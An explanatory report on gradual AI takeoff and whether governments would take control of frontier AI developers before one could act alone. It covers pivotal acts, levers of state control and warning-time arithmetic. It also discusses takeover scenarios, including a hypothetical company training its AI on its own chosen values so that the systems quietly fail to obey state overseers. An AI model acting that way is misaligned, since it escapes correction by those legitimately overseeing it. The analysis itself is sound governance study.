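# Gradual AI takeoff and the shift of decisive power from AI companies to states

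## What do gradual takeoff, decisive action and state control mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who study the risks of AI have argued for more than a decade about how long that period will last and who will be in charge during it. In many of the early scenarios, one research team, usually inside a company, pulled far ahead of the others and largely determined the future on its own. A rival view holds that if AI improves step by step and in public view, governments will take control of the leading developers, or build projects of their own, before any company can do this. The dispute is no longer purely speculative, because in 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to a commercial AI model. But it depends on a few terms that writers use in different ways.

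### Gradual and sudden takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

In this report, a gradual takeoff is one spread over years, in which weaker but already important systems come before the strongest ones. In a sudden takeoff, the weaker systems either matter little or arrive so shortly before the strongest that nobody has time to respond. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend), described the disagreement as being about what comes before very powerful AI. Christiano expected weaker systems to have already transformed the world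 by then. People who expected a sudden takeoff seemed to picture a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody in it was about to gain an overwhelming lead.

Christiano also proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. Takeoff counts as slow, in Christiano's terms, if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) For scale, an economy that grows by 3% a year needs about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

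Here are two invented series. Both start at 100, and both reach 1,000 at the end of year 7.

| End of year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 100 | 110 | 130 | 160 | 210 | 300 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Series B | 100 | 103 | 106 | 110 | 115 | 122 | 130 | 1,000 |

Series A passes because its output more than doubles between the end of year 0 and the end of year 4, two years before the first one-year doubling, from 480 to 1,000, begins. Series B fails because its output at the end of year 6 is just 23% above its level four years earlier, and it then rises almost eightfold in one year. Output does more than double over the four years to the end of year 7, from 110 to 1,000, but only because that period includes the jump. This is why the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts.

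The two series reach the same level in the same year, so the test does not depend on how soon powerful AI comes. In series A, the economy is ahead of series B at the end of every year from 1 to 6. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the word "slow" because readers assume it means they have more time. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and "gradual" and "sudden" make the same distinction.

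A takeoff that passes the test might also still seem sudden to people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is fixed at 100 and AI output reaches 100 in some year, AI output was about 33 the year before, and 11, 4 and 1 in the years before that. Total output over those five years is 101, 104, 111, 133 and 200, and the following year it is 400. The last step is the one-year doubling. Output also almost doubles over the four years before it, and ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling. Yet growth in the first of those four years is under 3%, and most of the increase comes in the fourth.

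A second difficulty is that output is only a proxy for power. Christiano chose it as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage. But a model that can break into a defence ministry's computers matters to that ministry long before its effects show up in growth statistics. A government may therefore become alarmed, and a developer may gain a dangerous lead, well before the economy speeds up.

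### Decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" also comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. It means a lead in capability large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* sets the standard at complete world domination, and adds that the notion is relative to circumstances, since a technology that would have let somebody dominate the world in the year 1000 might be no use for that today. The advantage therefore depends on the gap between the holder and everyone else, and no particular level of AI ability guarantees it.

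In *Superintelligence 7*, Grace (2014) led an online reading group through Bostrom's chapter, and participants used historical cases to consider how large the gap would have to be. One suggested the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted this example because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing capacity, in 1941 and 1942. In the remark most relevant to companies, Grace found it plausible that the bomb could have given the United States command of the world, but thought that a small team within the project would have struggled to seize that power for itself.

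In the same discussion, Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If the team became a thousand times more productive, it would be worth a trillion dollars a year, which is still less than the world spends on its armed forces. If it became ten thousand times more productive, it would have a modest share of world output. On this reasoning, a small developer gets a decisive strategic advantage only if its position changes very fast and takes others by surprise, for instance if AI research suddenly turned out to be worth most of the world's wealth and a company went from holding 0.01% of all resources to 90%. Without such a jump, Christiano thought, an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to overpower anyone. The estimate is rough, and budgets are a poor guide to what a superhuman hacker or weapons designer could do, but it shows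 how much the old picture depends on speed.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

One proposal is that a developer with such a lead should use it to perform a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* originally applied the term to any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The meaning has since narrowed to one action by one actor that ends the danger of someone building uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human and not under anyone's direction. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the best-known argument for such an act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, argues that knowledge and chips spread, so two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. In his view, a careful developer that builds only weak and harmless systems changes nothing, because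 a careless one catches up within months, so the careful developer has to use its AI to stop the rest. His example is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI models run. He says explicitly that this is not a plan but a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. He also argues that no gentler version exists, since any AI strong enough to stop every other project in the world is strong enough to be dangerous itself.

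Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agreed in 2022 that the world needs to change course but objected to having a single institution bring that about. Critch argued that a company planning to shut down its competitors by force would frighten them into racing harder and taking more risks. It would also have to hire people who are comfortable with sabotage, and would then have trouble trusting them. An easier path, in Critch's view, is to persuade influential outsiders who do not believe in the danger. The company will probably develop other startling capabilities before it reaches the strongest AI, and it can demonstrate them to these outsiders, who can then help bring in rules. Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many actors reach the same end with broad consent. One example is a worldwide defence system that would disable any hardware running a rogue AI. It would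 be a pivotal act if one company imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed a part of it under their own authority.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded and asked what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. A process with many participants may still need force against those who stay out, and Critch's example leaves open who would use it. But Critch's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, includes states among the actors from the start.

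### Why the actor was usually a company

Both arguments are nonetheless about AI companies. Yudkowsky pictures half a dozen would-be builders a few months apart, and he repeatedly names Facebook's research laboratory as the threat. Critch warns company teams against a plan that some people wanted them to adopt.

The most obvious reason is that companies were the ones developing frontier AI. As late as 2025, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom could name no national government publicly known to run its own frontier AI effort. (A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.) Governments also seemed not to be paying attention, and many people in the field thought they were unlikely to be persuaded to. If takeoff was also going to be sudden, officials would notice too late to decide anything.

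AI research also used to look easy to hide. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) reproduces a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book, which says that AI research needs only a personal computer and would be harder to monitor than projects with heavy equipment. That claim looks outdated now that training a leading model takes enormous data centres. But in the same passage, Bostrom wrote that once respected scientists believed superintelligence was close, intelligence agencies would probably start watching the leading groups, and a project that made enough progress could be "promptly nationalized". The idea that states might step in was there early on, but it played little part in the scenarios about pivotal acts.

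Decisive action means any action, whether by a company or a state, that settles who may build the most powerful AI and on what terms. Burning all the GPUs would qualify. So would a US-China treaty with working inspections, or a law that reserves the largest training runs for one licensed developer, provided that no foreign rival could ignore it.

### The ladder of state control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the term "nationalization" hides more than it explains, because it suggests a single transfer of ownership from shareholders to the state. The questions that matter are who has custody of a model, who may use it, and who decides on its release. A government can gain a say in all three long before it seizes anything. The article describes a staged escalation, which provides a useful scale of state control.

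On the lowest rung, visibility, a company must report large training runs and serious incidents, disclose its computing clusters and let officials test its models, but it still decides for itself what to do with a new model. On the rung of conditional permission, the company no longer decides entirely for itself. The government can hold back a release, limit the model to approved users, forbid the company to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run it), or have a say over dangerous abilities in biology and hacking.

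Operational integration goes further, because the state takes part in the work. The company develops some of its models in secret for defence or intelligence agencies, and these run in secure facilities. It comes to rely on the government for contracts and for priority access to chips and electricity. In return, the government directs some of the company's capacity, so that in a crisis the state's jobs run before other customers' jobs. The highest level is total nationalization, in which the state takes over both the ownership and the management of the company. The Cairo Review expects this only after the lower levels have failed or a crisis has struck. Soft nationalization is the process leading up to that point, in which the state gains control over a company's key decisions step by step without owning it.

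Governments need not climb the ladder in order. An intelligence agency can become a heavy user of a company's models while nobody in government has a legal right to block their release. The ladder is useful for specifying which decisions have passed from companies to the state. A government that can only test models has taken no decisive action, but one that can stop a training run might be able to take such action, at least against the companies within its reach.

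### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

Ownership is the highest degree of state control, but a state can own shares without reaching it. A share normally carries a right to profits and a right to vote, and a company can separate them. Bostrom describes an AI company with several classes of shares that all take part in profits, some with one vote each and some with a thousand. Suppose there are 990 one-vote shares and 10 thousand-vote shares, and every share earns the same profit. Whoever holds the 10 gets 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes. A host government can also exert control without owning any shares, by passing laws that stop the company from developing or selling a product.

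Two American deals from the summer of 2025 show the difference. In June the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for $14.9 billion. *Nippon completes acquisition of US Steel* (Rahn, 2025) reported that the agreement gave the US government a veto over corporate decisions. The government holds this power through a "golden share", which lets its holder outweigh all other shareholders in certain circumstances (Fortune, 2025). Nippon Steel owns US Steel and runs it from day to day, but according to PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site, the president can stop it from closing plants, moving jobs abroad or changing its headquarters, and can appoint an independent director.

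Two months later Intel, the chipmaker, announced that the government would buy $8.9 billion of its common stock. The purchase gave the government ownership but almost no formal power. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel as saying that the stake would be passive, with no board seat or special rights to information, and that the government would vote with the board, with limited exceptions. Some analysts wondered whether companies that wanted the president's favour would now order more of Intel's chips, which would give the government some influence, though more over Intel's customers than over Intel.

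## Why would gradual progress put states in charge before a company could act alone?

A company that performed a pivotal act would have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and that includes governments. *AI researchers don't understand the state*, a post from July 2026, concludes that the company would need to gain control of every government on Earth, and asks why governments would let it. If takeoff is sudden, they might not find out in time. If it is gradual, they may have years in which to notice, and the argument that they will take charge runs as follows:

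1. AI systems gain important capabilities well before any system gains decisive ones, which would give its developer a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Governments see these earlier capabilities.
3. Governments treat them as a matter of national security.
4. Governments have the means to take control of the developers.
5. Governments use those means in time, before a decisive capability exists.
6. Companies cannot resist.

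Therefore any decisive action belongs to states.

The first premise simply says that takeoff is gradual. The others are about how governments and companies behave while it happens.

### Would governments notice, and would they care?

Bostrom's 2014 book already contained much of this argument, including the prediction that governments would nationalize promising projects. He added that powerful states might try to acquire projects in other countries through espionage, bribery or military force, and destroy those they could not acquire.

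All of this requires a government to see the takeoff coming. Bostrom thought the difficulty depended on what the government wanted. An intelligence agency could keep track of the leading project by watching the few projects with the most resources. To prevent all unauthorized work, it would also have to find small teams and individuals, some of them hiding behind ordinary software businesses, and have highly skilled people read their code. Watching the leading projects is enough to stop a company from acting alone, since any company able to do that would be among them, but a government that wants to decide who may build powerful AI would have to find the small projects too.

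Bostrom also gave reasons why governments might fail at the easier task. Officials may be too rigid to understand what they see, the subject may become a political taboo, and industry may lobby against critics of a profitable business. Even if the agencies assess the situation correctly, political leaders may not listen. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began after the physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt still had doubts about the project after it had reached full size.

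In a short 2024 note, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd was more confident. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as a person at most mental work, and ASI is superintelligence.) Herd thinks politicians could well miss AI's importance until it is too late, but that national-security staff as a group could not. In Herd's view, older writing on alignment left governments out because it assumed the world would not be paying attention. That assumption makes much less sense if several years pass before any system could reliably carry out a pivotal act.

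Attention may not be enough, though, because an agency can know that a model exists without knowing what it can do. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so a dramatic advance could catch governments unprepared.

Governments are likely to treat AI as a security matter because it could threaten their monopoly on force. In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US military over the use of the company's AI models, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a state needs this monopoly, because if a private group can defeat its army, the state can no longer make laws or protect anybody. The US government does not let companies own nuclear weapons, and many people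 in the AI industry expect their systems to become at least as powerful.

Smith was building on Ben Thompson's article *Anthropic and Alignment* in Stratechery. Thompson objected that Anthropic wanted its unelected chief executive, Dario Amodei, to decide what the military could do with its models. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion, that the United States cannot tolerate "an independent power structure" that seeks to escape US control.

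This argument assumes that a state believes the industry's forecasts. Smith himself suspects that governments have not regulated AI agents as weapons because nobody has yet used them for a terrible attack, just as the world did not realise how destructive airliners could be until September 2001. If he is right, governments may become alarmed only after a disaster, when much of the time to respond may have gone.

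History gives the premise some support. In a March 2025 post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd notes that governments tried to control nuclear weapons, missile technology and cryptography once they saw that these could shift the balance of power. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and the spread of missiles moderately, but failed to control cryptography. Cryptography is the most worrying precedent because people can copy a trained AI model, like an encryption program, at almost no cost.

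### How would governments take control?

Herd and the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke agree that a government can control AI companies without owning them, but they picture the process differently. In 2024, Cheng and Katzke responded to Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that the United States would gather frontier AI into a single government project, which they thought unlikely. By their count, the industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion. They expected a takeover to meet fierce legal and political resistance, and officials to worry about losing the competition they credit for the American lead. They thought the government would instead use one policy tool after another as its security worries grew, and turn to total nationalization only as a last resort.

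They describe thirteen groups of levers, each ranging from light to heavy intervention. For compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), the government could first require companies to report what they have. It could then cap the amount a single project may use, demand permits for the newest chips, allocate the large clusters itself and finally own them. For management, it could begin by placing advisers in a company and end by choosing its executives.

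Three hypothetical scenarios show how the levers might combine. In the mildest, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers in 2027, and the United States restricts where key researchers may work and travel. In the second, the US government responds to news of Chinese drone swarms in 2029 by putting its own representatives on company boards and demanding military work. The government buys a company outright only in the third, set in 2035, when a biotech startup has an AI that can design viruses to target particular ethnic groups. It buys the startup and bans private research on the technique.

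Herd agreed that a Manhattan Project for AI was unlikely, but thought that Cheng and Katzke overestimated how hard the companies would be to control, because a couple of armed officials could arrive at a company and say that the government wants a say in every important decision. Herd's 2025 post describes a gentler version, in which officials visit each leading company and ask, unofficially, to follow its progress. The officials add that nobody would enjoy having Congress or the president involved, and they can ask for more later. Herd believes that existing laws on military technology make it unwise to refuse, and that governments in a crisis change the law or ignore it. Herd claims no expertise in law and checked the point about existing laws with chatbots, so Herd's view is weak evidence of what a court would allow.

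A company that did want to refuse would be in a weak position. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, considers how the first developer of AGI might become a de facto world government, and finds this least likely for a private company. The company's own government has far more physical force, can monitor the company, and can seize control once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful. Moving abroad would not help much because, as Herd observes, it would only change which armed government takes over. Forethought's conclusion does depend on the pace of progress. The faster capabilities grow, and the less a developer needs outside suppliers during that growth, the stronger it becomes relative to everyone else.

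A company could also resist a government takeover without weapons. *The US government may find it difficult to seize control* describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do most of its research. If the company distrusts the government and sees a takeover coming, it could prepare by, for instance, training those systems on values it chooses. Officials who later order the systems to serve the state would then have to check whether the systems really obey. The company's own staff would struggle to check this, and the government would probably have fewer people able to do it.

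One commenter replied that Washington could still shut down the data centres of a company it feared and let a more compliant company build the technology. That seems right, but it supports only part of the argument. The government could stop the company without being able to use its AI, and stopping companies at home would not by itself let it decide what happens in the rest of the world.

### Warning time and response delay

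A government that notices, cares and has the power to act can still be too late. The timing condition is easiest to see with some algebra. Let k be the number of times capability must double between the system that first alarms a government and the system that would let its developer act alone, and let each doubling take d months. The warning time is

W = k × d.

The response delay, D, is the time a government needs, once alarmed, to gain a given degree of control. The state moves first only if W > D.

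Capability has no natural unit, but one possible measure is the length of the tasks that a system can complete by itself. Take k = 6, purely as an illustration. Six doublings would take a system from one-day tasks to 64-day tasks. The warning time would be 36 months if each doubling takes six months, 6 months if each takes one month, and 6 weeks if each takes one week.

D depends on what the government is trying to do. The delays in this table are invented too.

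| Measure | Delay (D) | W = 36 months | W = 6 months | W = 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials get informal access to a company | 1 week | in time | in time | in time |
| Emergency ban on exporting a model | 1 month | in time | in time | in time |
| Law that requires a licence for large training runs | 12 months | in time | too late | too late |
| Company moves its best work into secure facilities under state direction | 24 months | in time | too late | too late |
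| Megaproject, a state-led programme to build frontier AI | 48 months | too late | too late | too late |

The true delays are uncertain, but the order is plausible. When the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in 2026, the people involved seem to have improvised the decision, according to The Cairo Review. A megaproject can't be improvised in the same way. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them building or operating its facilities, and the first bomb test came about three years after the US Army took charge in 1942. Secrecy would add to the delay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, so a state project that relied on their staff and systems would have to secure them first.

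An export ban may therefore come in time when a megaproject cannot. But the ban only keeps the model away from foreigners, and the company can still train and use it at home. Whether the state acts in time depends on how quickly it can take a measure that would prevent the company from acting alone, such as halting a training run or putting officials in charge of how the company uses a model. A quick measure can also allow time for a slower one. If an emergency order stops the largest training runs for a year, the legislature has an extra year to pass a licensing law, though developers in other countries carry on.

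This is also where Herd differs most from Cheng and Katzke. In the discussion of their piece, their side thought government involvement was at least as likely to grow over two to five years as to leap to total nationalization within a couple of months. That gradual process might fit into 36 months of warning, but it could not fit into six. In Herd's version, officials need only days to reach the company, so it could still work in a much faster takeoff, provided they know which decisions to ask about when they arrive.

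The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long, which may be too generous. If AI speeds up AI research, later doublings will take less time, and W becomes the sum of a series of shrinking intervals. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each one after it takes half as long as the one before. Six doublings then take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.1875 ≈ 11.8 months,

about a third of the 36 months in the constant case. The first two take nine months, so when a third of the doublings are complete, more than three quarters of the time has gone. A government that waits for two more doublings to be sure of its ground has less than three months left.

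Bostrom had a similar worry about the gap between rival projects. He imagined a takeoff in which a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reached the self-improvement stage. Leads of that size are not unusual. Bostrom estimated that in six strategic technologies of the Cold War period, the first country led the second by between about one month and five years. So even a year-long takeoff can leave one developer with a decisive advantage.

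It is also unclear what would prompt the government to act. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards firmer control: a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking or biology; military dependence on frontier models; a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough; and a large training run or a jump in capability that officials discover too late. In the last case, officials would lose part of the warning time before they began to respond.

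### Which failures would break the argument?

All six premises are empirical, and the argument needs all of them. If each had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. That number is only an illustration, and the conclusion would be at least that likely, because states could also end up in charge in other ways. For example, a government might build the strongest AI itself, or a foreign government might stop a company whose own government had ignored it.

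A company could still act alone if important capabilities did not come well before decisive ones, because governments would then have little or no warning. The same could happen if governments overlooked the early systems, saw AI as an ordinary industry, or lacked the power to control its developers. But if companies could resist only by making their AI useless to the state, they would not gain decisive power themselves, and the likely winner would be another developer, perhaps in another country.

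The premise that governments will act in time looks the most fragile, because it depends on both how fast the technology moves and how officials behave. Herd became more cautious about it, calling government control highly probable in the 2024 note but leaving open in the 2025 post whether governments will act soon enough to limit the number of AGI projects. In the post, Herd also reports that some alignment researchers are certain governments will and others are equally certain they won't.

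A government can also have plenty of time and do little with it. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, by the essayist Gwern, retells the early years of the nuclear age as if they lay in the future. The dangers were plain after Hiroshima, and experts thought the Soviet Union would need a decade or more to build a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to demand inspections and threaten to destroy the Soviet Union if it refused. Politicians did not adopt his plan or, in Gwern's view, do anything else that mattered, and the Soviet Union built its bomb in half the expected time.

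A commenter replied that the plan was terrible and rightly rejected, which is a reasonable view of a proposal that risked another world war. Either way, the case is evidence against assuming that a state with decisive power will use it, since the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. It is not evidence against state control of developers, because the US government had run the bomb project from the start.

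## Will progress be slow and visible enough for governments to respond in time?

A government can respond in time only if its warning time is longer than the time it needs to respond. Faster progress shortens the warning time, and secrecy means that part of it passes before officials know it has begun. Until recently, outsiders had to judge the speed of progress mostly from the models companies released. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements that AI companies usually keep to themselves, and Anthropic let an outside evaluator examine how quickly it was improving its models.

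### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Companies train large language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In the second stage, which relies on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, it learns to use its knowledge for tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

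In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models give the correct token an average probability (a geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%, so a modest improvement in prediction can accompany a large gain in capability. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

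In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. OpenAI had tested the models on a sample of its own code that it kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

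The measure leaves out the second stage of training, so it doesn't show that AI is now improving seven times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all of its progress came from the second stage. The measure therefore misses a lot of progress during the flat part of the curve, which makes the recent acceleration look larger than it was. The test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

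There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem, applied its stored-up improvements and used computing power it already had, so the curve should flatten again. I would not extend the new line far into the future on 13 data points. But the ordinary explanation is only partly reassuring for a government, because officials get less warning if a company can fit two years of delayed progress into about six months.

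### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The more worrying possibility is that AI is helping to build its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, based on an index of many benchmarks, was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

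A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of two things, the compute used for training and the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

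√(research labour × experiment compute).

To triple that rate of progress with the same compute, a company needs nine times as much research labour. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten after several months of faster progress, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about twelve times. If better models keep increasing that figure, the acceleration could compound, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

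But the doubling might instead have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced these models in 2024. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models show one similar change, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. Epoch AI, a research group, also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed none. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, which is consistent with part of Anthropic's speed-up being catch-up.

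Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its staff saw that evidence, so METR's judgement deserves more weight than an argument from public data alone. Even so, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

### What the forecasts imply for warning time

The METR report led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to revise its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all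 tasks before 2028.

They used several methods to reach these dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue gives July or September 2027, extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026. The methods share some inputs, though, and the METR report was the biggest reason for the change. The group's views have also changed a lot in one year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to 75%. By November they thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

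Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves itself at an increasing rate) will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and the two researchers' medians are more than a decade apart, but both think the early outcome is likely enough to need a plan.

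Governments might have little time to respond once AI took over AI research. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated how large an intelligence explosion could be if it were driven by better software, with no increase in compute. Its size depends on how much research speeds up at the start, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software is from its physical limits. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

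In the earlier invented case, a government has 36 months of warning. If progress runs twice as fast, it has 18, which is enough for a licensing law that takes 12 months but not for moving a company's best work into secure facilities, which takes 24. If three years of progress fit into one, the government has just the 12 months it needs to pass the law, and any faster pace makes the law late. If ten years fit into one, it has about three and a half months, enough for emergency orders and visits from officials but little else. These figures assume that the faster pace applies from the first alarm. A government that becomes alarmed years before AI takes over AI research has those years as well, which is a strong reason to act on early signs.

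### How capability can stay hidden

Officials may not see the early signs if AI companies make new systems available only to their own staff, which researchers at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, call "internal deployment". Apollo's paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will have growing reasons to do this. An AI that can do the work of their own researchers may be worth more to them in the laboratory than on the market, and releasing it would help their competitors. The paper collects the few public examples of delayed release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

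Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. They usually cited competition and a shortage of compute, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. Ten participants mentioned the need for revenue as a reason to release models. One startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors that sales are growing. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

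OpenAI's loss record documents a gap of this kind. Its chart includes an unnamed internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, the newest public model on the chart. The loss alone can't tell outsiders how much more the internal model can do. For Anthropic, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, compared internal and public models that shared dates on METR's graph and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 index points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. That is reassuringly small, but it covers only a couple of models. A delay also matters more when progress is fast. Six months of secrecy at twice the old pace hides a year of progress at the old one. (A company can also release a model to selected users only, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026.)

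Even a released model can be hard to assess. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. If one model scores 98% and its successor 99%, the test can't show whether the successor is slightly or vastly better. This has happened to many benchmarks, which is one reason OpenAI and METR now look at loss.

Companies also have reasons to hide what they know about their own progress. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Withholding information for these reasons may limit what officials can read much as deception would, even though neither motive involves deceiving a government.

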